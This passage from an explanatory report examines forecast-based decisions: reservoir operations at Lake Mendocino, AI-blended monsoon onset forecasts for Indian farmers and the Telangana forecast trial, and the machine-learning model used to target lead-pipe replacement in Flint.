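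These comparisons set the observed lake level against a calculated level under the old rule. The calculation is fairly reliable over one winter, because the old rule left operators little choice, but it is less certain over longer periods. Sonoma Water's *Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations* says the water saved in 2020 probably kept the lake from going dry in October 2021. The lake fell to about 12,500 acre-feet in that drought, according to CBS News' *Lake Mendocino reservoir at capacity; will use new water release guidelines*, so subtracting the 11,000 saved leaves almost nothing. But some of the saved water must have evaporated or flowed downstream by then, and managers with a lower lake would probably have cut deliveries sooner.

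Later gains were larger, partly because they include Lake Sonoma, where the Corps began using forecasts in 2023. *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* (FIRO), by Talbot and Yeates (2026), who lead the Corps' work on FIRO, reports the savings as the number of homes supplied. At two homes per acre-foot, its figures for the two lakes come to 24,000 acre-feet in 2023, 29,000 in 2024, 25,000 in 2025 and 29,000 in 2026. Sonoma Water gives 26,000 for 2025 and 33,000 for 2026. The Corps and Sonoma Water both run the programme, and these are their own estimates.

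Talbot and Yeates value the water saved across all sites at $124.8 million, compared with $93.4 million spent on research. They value every acre-foot at about $1,000, but water saved before a drought is probably worth far more, and water saved before a wet spring may be worth nothing, as in 2019.

There is less evidence on floods. In February 2019 a storm stalled over the basin, which forecasters had not predicted, and Guerneville flooded. Operators had less warning than they expected but still managed the lake safely. In water year 2025 they emptied flood space ahead of storms five times. Sonoma Water reports no increase in downstream flooding over the seven years of trials. But even under the old rule, water would have gone over the spillway only about once in 33 years, so the chance of seven winters without a spill was already about 80%. The case for FIRO in rare floods therefore still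 depends on the simulations.

Sonoma Water says that a permanent new rule made storage at Lake Mendocino 20% higher in water year 2026, the rule's first year. The lake was still low enough on 16 April that the river's official water supply condition changed from "normal" to "dry". By November the Corps had closed both boat ramps, and the lake was more than 7 feet lower than a year earlier (The Mendocino Voice's *Army Corps closes both Lake Mendocino boat ramps as water drops* (2026)). Forecasts help operators keep water that reaches the lake, but they cannot make up for missing rain or for the further cuts in Eel River water in 2021 and 2023.

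### Who decides, and what a bad forecast can cost

Sonoma Water runs the software at least once a day in winter and spring, and several times a day during large storms. Its staff use the results to recommend releases to the Corps. The Corps decides how much to release when the lake is above the guide curve, and Sonoma Water decides when the lake is at or below it.

During the trials, the Corps' operators chose on a screen between the release under the old manual, the release calculated by the ensemble rule, and one they entered themselves. A separate model checked the choice against the physical and legal limits. Only the Corps' San Francisco office could send the chosen schedule to the river forecasters, who used it to predict flows downstream. Operators did not have to follow the software, so the simulated gains describe a system that allowed operators less discretion than the real one.

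Under the 2020 trial, the Corps needed Sonoma Water's approval to follow a software recommendation to lower the reservoir below the guide curve, because doing so would release water stored for supply. This requirement protects the supply, but it also means two agencies must agree while a storm is approaching.

Changing the rule takes much longer than overriding it. The project's steering committee asked for the first major deviation on 1 November 2017, and the commander of the Corps' South Pacific Division approved it exactly a year later. On 8 October 2025, the Corps approved the updated manual, its first to include FIRO formally. The manual does not move the legal boundary between flood space and water supply, but gives the Corps' water manager discretion over a band of storage above that boundary. A dispute like the one over Wivenhoe would therefore be more about how the manager used that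 discretion than about whether to use forecasts.

The band also limits the damage from a wrong forecast. If forecasters predict a storm that never comes, the operators lose some water. If forecasters miss a storm, it could arrive with the lake at 80,050 acre-feet instead of 68,400. The extra 11,650 acre-feet would take up about a quarter of the space that the old rule kept empty below the spillway. In the trials, operators had to release any water above the band as quickly as they could, whatever the forecast.

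Without a forecast, the operators would lose their main reason for holding extra water. They could return to the guide curve and release everything above it, but in a dry winter that would repeat the loss of 2012. Jasperse and colleagues argue that agencies should maintain forecasts as carefully as river gauges, since operators now depend on both.

### Why atmospheric rivers matter

Lake Mendocino suits this method unusually well. Its floods and most of its water come from atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that cross the Pacific. The largest storms, almost all of them atmospheric rivers, account for 84% of the variation in yearly rainfall. They can form across half the width of the ocean, so forecasters have several days to track them.

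Forecasts have to be accurate three to five days ahead, because operators take about two days to release the extra water, which then takes one to three days to pass Guerneville. Operators of a dam with a larger outlet or a shorter river below it could need less notice. At Lake Mendocino, correct forecasts of dry weather are just as important, because they let operators keep water in the lake.

Rain is less predictable in other parts of the United States. Talbot and Yeates compared forecasts of heavy rain one to three days ahead across the country, using data from 2000 to 2019. Forecast skill was highest in the West and fairly high in New England and the mid-Atlantic states. It was lower in the centre and the Southeast, where thunderstorms and tropical weather bring much of the heavy rain. Because the comparison stopped at three days, even high skill may not be enough for a dam that needs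 five days' notice.

The Corps is now screening federal dams across the country to see where FIRO might work. It looks for skilful forecasts, short lead times, conflicts between reservoir uses that flexibility could ease, and local agencies willing to cooperate. A 2024 law requires it to include FIRO whenever it updates a reservoir's manual, "to the maximum extent practicable". That qualification matters most in the Southeast, where relying on five-day rain forecasts could leave too little space for a storm's runoff.

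The programme now covers 20 dams, with six in California, one in Washington and 13 in Oregon. They include Prado Dam in southern California, and New Bullards Bar and Oroville dams on the Yuba and Feather rivers farther north. By July 2026 only Lake Mendocino had a fully updated manual. Operators at Prado have already saved water, about 6,100 acre-feet in 2024 but only about 650 in 2026. All of the California sites are in a region affected by atmospheric rivers, so success there would not show that the method works in Georgia or Kansas.

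### Keeping the forecasts good enough

The operators at Lake Mendocino rely on other agencies' forecasters and aircraft. In water year 2026, crews made 68 flights into or near atmospheric rivers and dropped 1,566 instruments to measure them. Forecasters feed such measurements into global weather models. In June, after the Corps and another federal agency asked for more support, the National Weather Service moved its river forecast centres under its national water office without relocating them.

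Losing experienced forecasters or cutting flights could make the rule less safe even if nobody changed the manual. Jasperse and colleagues proposed allowing more storage as forecasts improve. The Corps could use the same measures of forecast skill to reduce the extra storage if forecasts get worse.

Machine-learning weather models could help because, once trained, they can produce large ensembles with little computing power. The inflow forecasts in the 2019 and 2020 trials used conventional simulations of the atmosphere as their starting point. The project's researchers used machine learning for a smaller task, correcting systematic errors in those simulations. The trials therefore provide no direct evidence about operating a reservoir with a machine-learning weather model.

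Such a model would need to predict how much rain the largest storms will bring to a catchment of only 105 square miles, three to five days ahead. Good average scores for temperature or pressure around the world would not show that it can. Researchers could repeat the 1985–2017 simulation with the new model's forecasts, but a fair test would use only years left out of the model's training. Developers usually train these models on several decades of past weather, which may include the same storms, and the remaining years may contain very few floods.

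## Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

In the summer of 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers by text message. Each forecast came partly from two machine-learning weather models. The ministry did not know individual farmers' soil, savings or seed stock, so it told them when the rains were likely to start and left them to decide when to sow.

Scores from past years and from 2025 show how accurate these forecasts were. The best evidence on what farmers do with a monsoon forecast comes from a 2022 randomised trial in the state of Telangana that used a different forecast.

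### When to sow

Rain often falls for several days before the monsoon has settled in. A farmer who sows then can lose the seedlings in the dry spell that follows, but waiting shortens the growing season. *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) estimates that when the monsoon comes three weeks late, cotton growers lose 6.9% to 11.5% of their yield and rice growers lose 2.7% to 4.5%. Only about 55% of India's sown land has access to irrigation, according to Mint's *IMD to forecast monsoon arrival at block level*.

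Suppose a farmer would gain 2,000 rupees by sowing after an early shower instead of waiting two weeks. If a dry spell follows, she gains nothing and loses 5,000 rupees' worth of seed and labour. By the cost-loss rule, she should wait if the chance of a dry spell is above 2,000/7,000, or 29%. A neighbour who could gain the same amount but saved his own seed, and would lose only 1,000 rupees' worth, should wait only if the chance is above 67%. If the chance is 40%, she should wait and he should sow.

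The India Meteorological Department (IMD) has long forecast when the monsoon will reach Kerala, at the country's southern tip. But that date is only weakly correlated with the start of the rains elsewhere (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026, *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*).

### Two weather models and a century of rain gauges

A team led from the University of Chicago chose the models for the ministry. In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) compared six machine-learning models and one conventional simulation with rain-gauge records. They started new forecasts twice a week from early May, as a working forecaster would, so the test exposed false alarms. Nearly all the models predicted the monsoon's onset better than the historical average date did at up to 15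 days ahead. At 16 to 30 days, most did no better than the average, and the ensembles were overconfident.

The team chose NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physical equations with a neural network, and AIFS, a purely data-driven model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The choice was partly practical, because one alternative, GenCast, needed roughly 100 times as much computing, and the code for another was not public.

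Neither model alone could predict the start of the monsoon. The team defined the start as the first five-day wet spell of normal strength for the area, provided no ten-day dry spell followed within 30 days. To predict such a start 15 days ahead, a model would have to forecast rain 45 days ahead, which none can do reliably.

Aitken and colleagues therefore added a statistical model of what a well-informed farmer would already expect. It takes the start dates recorded in each area since 1901 and, as the season goes on, rules out those that have passed:

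P(start next week, given no start yet) = P(start next week) / P(start after today).

According to records for one area of southern India, the monsoon has a 9% chance of starting in the week after 26 June and about a 21% chance of starting any time after 26 June. If it has not started by that date, the chance that it will start in the following week is 42% (calculated before rounding).

A regression then combined this estimate with the two rainfall forecasts, using weights fitted to past years for each source and lead time. It also gave a predicted wet spell less weight at times of year when a dry spell was likely to follow. It produced a probability that the monsoon would start in each of the next four weeks, or later.

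The team tested the blend by leaving out each year from 2000 to 2024 in turn, fitting the regression to the other years and scoring its forecasts for the missing year. They used the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened (1 if the monsoon started that week, 0 if not). One week ahead, the blend scored about 15% better than the statistical model alone. The advantage shrank with lead time but lasted for four weeks, or three in a second test on 1965–1978. NeuralGCM without the gauge records did not beat the statistical model beyond a week or two, even after calibration. At the longer lead times, much of the value of what the ministry called AI-based forecasts therefore came from old rainfall records.

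These scores may be slightly inflated, because the weather models were trained on data from many of the same years. The 2025 season was a cleaner test, since the team archived its forecasts publicly as it produced them.

### From five probabilities to a text message

Suppose the blend gives a 5% chance that the monsoon will start this week, 10% next week, 40% in the third week, 25% in the fourth and 20% later. A message that predicted the third week would have a 60% chance of being wrong. Advice to wait would suit the woman in the earlier example better than her neighbour. Both could use a message that gave a 15% chance of continuous rain starting within two weeks.

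Precision Development's *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* (2025) describes how the organisation led the design of the messages and tested them with farmers. Testing matters because people's understanding of a probability depends on the wording, and a farmer could take 15% to mean that 15% of the district will get rain. In focus groups, farmers said they did not generally count April or May rain as monsoon rain, even if no dry spell followed, so the team ignored any start before the monsoon had reached Kerala.

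### What happened in 2025

The monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, but by 29 May it had stopped moving north, and it stayed there for more than two weeks. A farmer who took the early arrival in Kerala as a signal to sow could have lost the crop. Both weather models, in runs started on 20 May, predicted the early burst of rain and the dry weeks after it. Masiwal and colleagues give these scores for central India, before any blending:

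| Days ahead | Forecast | Average error (days) | False alarms | Missed starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | Historical average | 6.0 | 17.5% | 39% |
| | AIFS | 2.3 | 3.8% | 18.5% |
| | NeuralGCM | 2.5 | 8.2% | 17% |
| 16–30 | Historical average | 6.0 | 28.6% | 17.6% |
| | AIFS | 6.8 | 34% | 23.9% |
| | NeuralGCM | 4.9 | 29.9% | 11.8% |

The models were much better than the average date up to 15 days ahead. Beyond that, AIFS was worse on every measure, and NeuralGCM had slightly more false alarms.

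The blended forecasts that the ministry sent had a Brier score about 20% better than that of fixed historical averages. The improvement was this large partly because the season was unusual and the averages predicted it poorly. The blend was about as accurate as in a typical year.

The ministry said the forecasts had correctly identified the pause, according to Sakshi Post's *AI-based weather forecasting*. The claim is fair, but neighbouring areas shared the same pause, so the result is closer to one success than to dozens. The evaluation also leaves out some late messages. In seven of the 28 forecast areas, the rains had started, by the team's agricultural definition, before the first message went out. The ministry kept sending forecasts until the IMD, which uses a different definition, had declared that the monsoon had reached at least half of an area. Some farmers could therefore have received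 a forecast of rains that had already begun.

### A finer forecast in 2026

In May 2026 the IMD launched its own system, which combines conventional models with AI. Every Wednesday it issues probabilistic monsoon forecasts for 3,196 blocks (sub-districts), up to four weeks ahead, according to Business Standard's *IMD launches two AI-enabled monsoon forecast models for first time in India* (2026). LatestLY's *IMD New Monsoon Forecast System* (2026) describes plans to distribute the forecasts through phones, television, vegetable markets and rural self-help groups.

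On 15 May 2026, the India Meteorological Department predicted that the monsoon would reach Kerala by 26 May, five days early (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, *When the rains miss 'Ashar'*, 2026). It arrived late (Sangomla, *Monsoon 2026 has arrived, but India's rain season begins under El Niño*, 2026). By 23 June the agriculture minister was reporting 43% less rain than normal (Moneycontrol Hindi, *315 जिलों में कम बारिश की आशंका*, 2026).

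The Kerala forecast is a separate product, so its failure does not show that the block forecasts were wrong, but there is little evidence that they were accurate. The science minister gave their average error as four days when he launched the system, before it had been tested over the season. That figure also means little without knowing how far ahead the forecasts were made. To evaluate the system, researchers would need to compare each Wednesday's probabilities with the rain that fell in each block.

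### The trial in Telangana

J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers' in India* describes an experiment by Burlig and colleagues in 250 villages, with about five farming households in each. The researchers randomly chose 100 villages to receive a forecast and 50 to receive index insurance, which pays out when a measure such as rainfall passes a set level. The other 100 received neither.

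The Potsdam Institute for Climate Research in Germany issued the forecast about 40 days before the monsoon. Farmers heard that the rains would probably start between 11 and 19 June, pause from 20 to 29 June and then become continuous. The message included no percentages. The forecast had been accurate in each of the previous ten years, but when researchers tested it over the past fifty years, it was accurate in only about 73% of them. A method with 73% accuracy has only about a 4% chance of being right ten years in a row, so the recent record probably overstates the method's accuracy.

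The researchers asked farmers when they expected the monsoon, both before and after the forecast. Afterward, the expectations of farmers who received the forecast were 26% closer to the true date than those of farmers in comparison villages. If a typical comparison farmer were off by ten days, a farmer with the forecast would be off by a little over seven.

The forecast was for an average year, so it was bad news for farmers who had expected early rain and good news for those who had expected late rain. The table compares each group with farmers who had similar expectations but no forecast. The farm profit figures appear to exclude farmers affected by a flood that hit many of the villages in July.

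| Outcome | Bad news: rain later than expected | Good news: rain earlier than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Land planted | 22% less | 21% more |
| Farm spending | Probably lower, but uncertain | Considerably higher |
| Crops | 31% less likely to add a new crop | 36% more likely to grow a cash crop |
| Farm profit | $341 lower, imprecise | $493 higher, imprecise |
| Profit from other businesses | $80 higher, imprecise | $44 lower, imprecise |

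Farmers who already expected an average monsoon did not change their plans. This pattern is good evidence that the forecast itself caused the changes, because a general boost from the researchers' attention would not have pushed the other two groups in opposite directions.

The evidence that farmers became better off is weaker. Across all three groups, food consumption per person rose by 7%, or about 90 US cents over 30 days. A welfare index rose by 0.06 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.048. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 5% of the time. Non-food consumption and livestock holdings did not change.

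Farmers who received bad news apparently earned less from farming than similar farmers without the forecast, even though cutting back should have saved them money if they had been about to plant too much. The extra $80 from other businesses would replace less than a quarter of the loss. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the forecast hurt these farmers, and they may have valued the lower risk. But the welfare result pools all farmers, so it does not show that this group gained.

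### Does a changed plan show a benefit?

Aitken and colleagues argue that if forecasts are calibrated and include what farmers already know, and farmers understand them correctly, they will change plans only when the new plan is better given the odds. Profits in one season are a poor test of that decision, because a farmer may sensibly prepare for an 80% risk of flood in a year when no flood comes.

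Farmers may use forecasts to protect themselves in bad years rather than to raise their average profit. In one paper's example, a farmer without a forecast earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought, which happens one year in ten. With a forecast, she buys insurance when the risk is high. Her average income falls from 90 to 89.7, but she never earns less than 16.

The argument is sound given its assumptions, but farmers also change plans when they misread a message or trust an overconfident forecast. Counting changed plans therefore cannot replace checking that forecasts are well calibrated and that farmers understand them. Measuring farmers' welfare over several seasons would test whether the assumptions hold.

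The evidence that the 2025 programme's forecasts were accurate is much stronger than the evidence on how they affected farmers' decisions. Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* (2025) says that the forecasts helped farmers adjust their planting. The Telangana trial makes this plausible, but it tested a different forecast, which was issued earlier, and in a different year. Precision Development's *Monsoon onset forecast dissemination to farmers in India Kharif 2025* describes a comparison of 1,007 farmers who received voice calls and texts with 1,051 who received only texts. Because both groups received the forecast by text, the comparison can show what the calls added but not the effect of the texts.

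### One forecast for a million farmers

Each forecast area in 2025 measured two degrees of latitude by two of longitude, roughly 220 by 210 kilometres. The 28 areas held 38 million farmers, so each forecast served more than a million on average. One village can get heavy rain while another 100 kilometres away stays dry, so a forecast that is right for the area will still be wrong for some villages.

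The team left out areas where start dates varied widely from place to place, and areas where dry spells often followed the first rains. This avoided sending unreliable forecasts, but it also excluded many of the farmers most exposed to a false start. The IMD's smaller blocks may help, though a finer map is not necessarily more accurate. Masiwal and colleagues used a gauge record that relies on 1,380 stations across India, fewer than half the number of blocks.

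Farmers who follow the same forecast also make their mistakes in the same years. Suppose 1,000 farmers each rely on their own judgement and each has a 30% chance of sowing at the wrong time. If their mistakes are independent, about 300 will go wrong each year, and rarely fewer than 270 or more than 330. If they all follow a forecast that is wrong one year in five, the average falls to 200 a year, but when the forecast is wrong, all 1,000 lose their seed. They then need replacement seed and loans in the same week, and no neighbour has a crop to share.

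Farmers' mistakes are not independent, since they watch the same sky and talk to each other, but their expectations differ more than one might expect. In Telangana, some farmers expected the monsoon up to four weeks earlier than others, and 46% of the variation in expectations was between farmers in the same village. A trusted forecast reduces this variation. Giving the forecast as a probability preserves some of it, because farmers with different thresholds for acting will respond differently to the same 40% chance, whereas an instruction to sow on Monday would lead everyone to sow at the same time.

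Even a correct forecast could reduce farmers' incomes if a million of them respond by planting more cotton and the price falls. Aitken and colleagues assume that one farmer's decision does not affect another's income. The trial could not test this assumption, because five households in a village are too few to affect the market price.

### Who can use the forecast, and who pays when it is wrong

To plant more when good rains are forecast, farmers need land, labour and usually credit. If the forecast is for poor rains, they need another source of income, and only 14% of the Telangana sample owned a business outside farming. Landless labourers who never see the forecast may also lose work when farmers cut back. Text messages miss people who have no phone or cannot read, so it makes sense to add voice calls and notices at markets.

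When a forecast is wrong, the farmer loses seed and growing time. The ministry and the modellers lose some credibility, and farmers may then rely too little on the next forecast. A single failure is hard to hold anyone responsible for, because one event cannot show whether the forecasts were calibrated. The public archive of forecasts helps outsiders check whether the probabilities were right over many areas and years.

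Insurance could move some of the loss away from farmers. In the trial, insured farmers who expected early or average rains invested more, while those who expected late rains did not respond. The forecast and the insurance went to different villages, so the trial does not show how they would work together. An insurer would also have to stop selling policies before the forecast came out, or farmers would buy mainly in years when it predicted poor rains. More cheaply, the government could keep a seed reserve for areas where the rains fail after a forecast that favoured sowing. The reserve would have to be large, because a wrong forecast could leave a million farmers needing seed at once.

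## Finding lead pipes in Flint

In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, switched its drinking water supply to the Flint River to save money. Officials failed to treat the river water properly, and it corroded the service lines, the pipes that connect each building to the water main. Lead from those pipes entered the tap water. Two years later the city began replacing every service line made of lead or galvanized steel, but nobody had a reliable list of the homes with these pipes.

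Researchers at the University of Michigan built a machine-learning model to predict where the hazardous pipes were. The city used its predictions in 2016 and 2017, stopped using them in 2018, and returned to them in 2019 under an amended court settlement. Dropping the model was a case of under-reliance that started because city leaders worried about how residents would react to the predictions, not because anyone had lost faith in the model.

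### Unreliable records and expensive digs

The water department had more than 100,000 handwritten index cards, and officials also found old maps with notes on each property. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) compared these records with pipes that crews or inspectors had since seen. About a quarter of the 1,489 lines listed as copper contained lead or galvanized steel, while 24 of the 84 listed as lead were copper throughout. Crews had mostly dug where they expected lead, so the error rates for the whole city may have been different.

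A service line has two parts. The public part runs from the main to a shut-off valve near the edge of the property, and the private part runs from the valve into the basement. An inspector can see the end of the private part without digging, but the public part is underground. If either part was hazardous, the home needed a new line.

The programme paid contractors $5,000 to replace a line and $2,500 for a dig that found only copper. A hydrovac truck, which loosens soil with a jet of water and sucks it out of a small hole, could check a line for about $250. These checks failed 20% to 25% of the time because the truck cannot dig through pavement. A $250 check that could prevent a $2,500 dig is worthwhile under the cost-loss rule when the chance of copper is above 10%, or about 13% if a quarter of the checks fail.

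### How the model chose where to dig

The method of Abernethy and colleagues works as follows:

1. The researchers combined city data on 55,893 properties, including each building's age, value and location, with the old pipe records, water tests, inspections of the private pipes in more than 3,000 homes, and the results of every dig so far.
2. An algorithm called XGBoost built a series of small decision trees, each of which corrected errors left by the earlier ones. For each unchecked home, it estimated the probability that the public part was hazardous and the probability that the private part was.
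3. A second statistical model adjusted these estimates by voting precinct. If crews had dug at only two homes in a precinct and found lead at both, the model did not treat every home there as certain to have lead. It kept the precinct's estimate close to the city average until there were more local results.
4. For replacements, the method recommended the homes with the highest probabilities.
5. For hydrovac checks, it favoured homes that would teach the model most, typically those with a predicted risk near 70%.
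6. Crews recorded what they found in an app, and the researchers updated the model.

The hydrovac checks also helped correct a bias in the data. The first 250 or so verified homes were mostly in three neighbourhoods, and officials had picked them because they expected lead. A model trained only on those homes would have predicted too much lead elsewhere. Officials gave the researchers wide discretion over the checks, and the researchers used some to sample homes across the city. Such sampling helps avoid the feedback loop that can affect poaching patrols, but some checks will find only copper. In simulations, hydrovac crews sent to the riskiest homes found hazardous pipes 91% of the time, but the researchers' rule saved more money.

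The model was tested on a random quarter of the homes verified by September 2017 and classified 91.6% of them correctly. It caught 97% of the hazardous lines but flagged 27% of the safe ones. (One passage in the paper gives 27% as the share of hazardous lines missed, but that does not fit its other figures.) Many of the test homes probably had neighbours in the training data, which makes prediction easier. *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) describes a stricter test that puts each neighbourhood entirely in either the training data or the test data.

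Abernethy and colleagues also simulated what would have happened if the city had followed their method from the start. Wasted replacement visits fell from 18.8% to 2% in the simulation, and the cost per replacement fell by about 11%. The actual results were worse because the city had not followed the method closely. The researchers acknowledge that they had less influence over replacements than over hydrovac checks, because choosing homes for replacement was politically harder. Some of the credit for the results of 2016 and 2017 therefore belongs to the programme's managers, led by Michael McDaniel, a retired National Guard general.

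### Hit rates of 70% and 15%

At the end of 2017 the city hired AECOM, a large engineering firm, to run the programme, and AECOM did not use the model's predictions to choose homes. Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019), first published in The Atlantic, compares the results. Before AECOM took over, crews checked 8,833 homes and replaced pipes at 6,228 of them, or about 70%. In 2018, up to mid-December, they checked 10,531 homes and found hazardous pipes at 1,567, or 15%. Some accounts give the first figures for 2017 alone, but Bridge Michigan, citing the city, gives them for 2016 and 2017 together.

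Webb and colleagues use slightly different prices, $5,000 for a replacement and $3,000 for a dig that finds copper. If r is the hit rate, the average cost of replacing one pipe, including the wasted digs, is

5,000 + (1/r − 1) × 3,000.

That comes to about $6,300 at the earlier hit rate and $22,200 at the 2018 rate. Both figures are too high because some homes needed only a hydrovac check.

Other accounts give different hit rates, mostly because they count different things:

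| Hit rate | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | Up to September 2017 | Visits intended to replace a line |
| 70.5% | 2016–2017 | All homes checked (6,228 of 8,833) |
| 16% | 2018, earlier count | All homes checked (1,360 of 8,410) |
| 15% | 2018, to mid-December | All homes checked (1,567 of 10,531) |
| 21% | 2018 | Unclear |

Eric Schwartz, one of the modellers, used the narrower definition when he gave a rate of 80% to 82% in Michigan Public's *In Flint, algorithm predicts lead pipe locations as replacement work continues* (2019). That definition leaves out hydrovac checks, many of which were at homes the researchers had chosen because their pipe material was uncertain. Schwartz and Jacob Abernethy later founded the company BlueConduit, whose website compares roughly 80% with 15%. The fairer comparison, 70% with 15%, still shows a very large fall.

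The 21% figure comes from a statistical analysis submitted to the court. MLive reported the analysis, and Water Online's *Flint Returns To Machine Learning Solution For Lead Line Replacement* (2019) quotes it. Webb and colleagues put the hit rate below 20% in every month of 2018, so the court analysis probably counted a different set of digs.

### Had crews already dug the likeliest homes?

The hit rate was bound to fall somewhat. Crews had started in the areas with the most lead, so the homes left at the beginning of 2018 were safer on average. Alan Wong, who managed the project for AECOM, told Bridge Michigan that the last pipes would naturally be harder to find.

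But crews had not run out of homes likely to have hazardous pipes. According to Webb and colleagues, the model predicted hit rates of 84% to 93% in the five riskiest precincts. Crews dug at only 74 homes there in 2018 and found hazardous pipes at nearly all of them. In the five precincts they visited most, they dug at 1,565 homes and found hazardous pipes at about 130. The pattern was similar across wards, which are larger than precincts. Route Fifty reports that from January to August, crews found lead at 156 of 163 homes in the Fifth Ward but only 46 of 1,220 in the Second.

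The hit rate also recovered from 15% to 70% after the city returned to the model, according to the researchers' figures in BlueConduit's *Flint replaces more lead pipes using predictive model, researchers say*, a summary of an MLive report. That could not have happened if crews had already checked the homes likely to have lead pipes.

But the comparison does not isolate the effect of machine learning. In 2018 the city also changed its contractor, spread the work across every ward, told crews to dig at every house on chosen blocks and stopped using hydrovacs partway through the year. Old records and knowledge of when each area was built pointed to many of the same neighbourhoods as the model. If AECOM had started with older houses in the Fifth Ward, it would probably have found far more lead. There is strong evidence that targeted digging worked better than what the city did in 2018, but weaker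 evidence that the model worked better than a simpler way of targeting. XGBoost did better than a standard regression on past data, but nobody tested it in the field against a rule of thumb.

### Worse than picking homes at random

The analysis submitted to the court concluded that the 2018 method found lead less often than random digging would have. Bridge Michigan attributes the analysis to Schwartz, who had an interest in the result, but the programme's final totals also support the conclusion. Crews had inspected about 31,000 lines by July 2026 and replaced roughly 11,000, according to Michigan Public's *The decade long effort to replace Flint's lead service lines is complete* (2026). Subtracting the work done by the end of 2017 leaves about 22,200 homes, of which 4,800 had hazardous pipes. Crews choosing at random from those homes would have found hazardous pipes about 22% of the time,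 compared with 15% in 2018.

The totals support Schwartz's conclusion, with two reservations. They are rounded, although the random rate would still be 19% if the true number of replacements was 10,500. They may also include vacant homes that were not eligible in 2018, which could move the rate either way.

Crews did worse than chance because they dug most where there were the fewest lead pipes to find. Almost a third of the digs up to August were in the Second Ward. Dimple Chaudhary, a lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group suing the city, said the city could not explain how it chose which areas to dig in.

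Judging by the same totals, the model probably overestimated how much lead there was. In a court filing, Schwartz estimated that between 4,964 and 6,119 homes still had hazardous lines. Crews replaced only about 4,800 lines after 2017, including those they had found before he made the estimate, so even his lower figure was probably too high. In the five precincts that crews visited most in 2018, the model's predictions implied about 300 hazardous pipes, more than twice the number found. The model ranked areas well but seems to have overstated the risk in the safer ones. BlueConduit says digs had confirmed by 2019 that about 50% of Flint homes had hazardous lines, but the share in the final totals is about 35%.

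### The case for checking every home

A crew following the model might replace the pipe at one house and skip the house next door. Mayor Karen Weaver said residents complained, "You did my neighbor's house and you didn't do mine." Her administration also did not want to tell council members that there was no work in their districts, according to Wong. He thought residents would not accept a computer's prediction that their pipes were safe. Residents could see a copper pipe in an open trench, but they could not check the prediction themselves. They had good reason to doubt it, since officials had dismissed their complaints about the water during the crisis.

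Weaver also had a safety argument, because the small hydrovac holes had missed lead or steel on at least seven lines in which different metals were joined. She cancelled the hydrovac contract and required 10-foot trenches, which cost at least $1,700 each. The missed metal was a reason to dig larger holes, but it didn't justify ignoring predictions about where to dig. One councilwoman suggested slightly larger hydrovac holes.

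A high hit rate is also a different goal from removing every lead pipe. A city could keep its hit rate at 95% by stopping early and leaving hundreds of lead pipes in the ground. To find the last few, crews have to dig up many copper pipes, so a low hit rate near the end of a programme can mean that they are being thorough. In Flint in 2018, though, thousands of hazardous pipes remained, many in places where everyone expected lead.

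If a city intends to check every home, a model changes only the order in which crews visit them. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 homes have lead pipes and crews can check 5,000 homes a year, so the work takes two years in any order. If the order is random, about 1,000 households with lead wait until the second year. If the model puts 90% of the lead pipes in the first half of the list, only 200 do. Schwartz supported checking every line, but wanted crews to start with the homes most likely to have lead.

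Spreading digs evenly treated neighbourhoods alike but left more people drinking water from lead pipes for longer. The city could have promised every household a check by a fixed date and explained that the order depended on risk. It could also have kept a few crews working in each ward, though this would have slowed the work somewhat. Residents who distrusted the city might still not have believed the date.

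Besides politics, the change of contractors was an obstacle. AECOM signed its contract on 28 December 2017, after McDaniel's had ended, so the two teams never worked together. Schwartz sent Wong five emails between January and May 2018 and received no reply, according to a court declaration. Wong said AECOM had only a map of risk by area, while Schwartz said his team had offered a probability for every address. Wong later told Bridge Michigan that the model's accuracy was "not to be disputed", but the city he worked for had decided not to follow its advice.

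### The 2019 settlement and the end of the programme

A court-enforced settlement from 2017 already required Flint to find and remove the hazardous lines and the state to pay up to $97 million. In NRDC's *City Misleads Flint Residents*, the plaintiffs argued that the settlement required the city to target the homes most likely to have these lines. The state agreed that the city was in breach and stopped reimbursing it in November 2018.

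The city conceded in February 2019, and the court amended the settlement in March. NRDC's *Settlement Agreement in Safe Water Lawsuit Amended to Improve Lead Pipe Removal* (2019) describes the new terms. Crews had to begin with about 4,500 homes that the model ranked as most likely to have hazardous lines, as the plaintiffs had wanted. The city planned to dig at all the remaining homes afterwards, in keeping with the mayor's promise to check every home. The city also renewed AECOM's contract, with an extra $1.1 million.

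The work still took years longer than planned. The city missed its original deadline of January 2020 and a later one in September 2022, when more than a thousand residents were still waiting for their pipes to be checked, according to NRDC's *Federal Judge Finds Flint Violated Settlement*. The pandemic caused part of the delay. The city had also refused to dig in two neighbourhoods, according to the court's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement*. In March 2024 a federal judge found the city in civil contempt for its handling of the programme (Michigan Public, *Federal judge finds city of Flint in civil contempt*, 2024). By then only about 30 addresses still needed checking, but NRDC estimated that nearly 2,000 homes had unrepaired damage from the digging (reported by Bridge Michigan), which better predictions of where the lead was would not have fixed.

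In 2025 the city said it had completed the work the settlement required. Hundreds of pipes may have remained in the ground, according to CBS News, because the settlement did not cover vacant homes and let owners refuse. The state took over the work on those properties. In July 2026 Michigan Public reported that the replacement effort was complete except for about 30 lines that crews had not inspected, mainly because they could not get the owners' permission. Flint's water has consistently tested within the legal limits for lead, but many residents still do not trust it.

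### Predicted pipes in other cities

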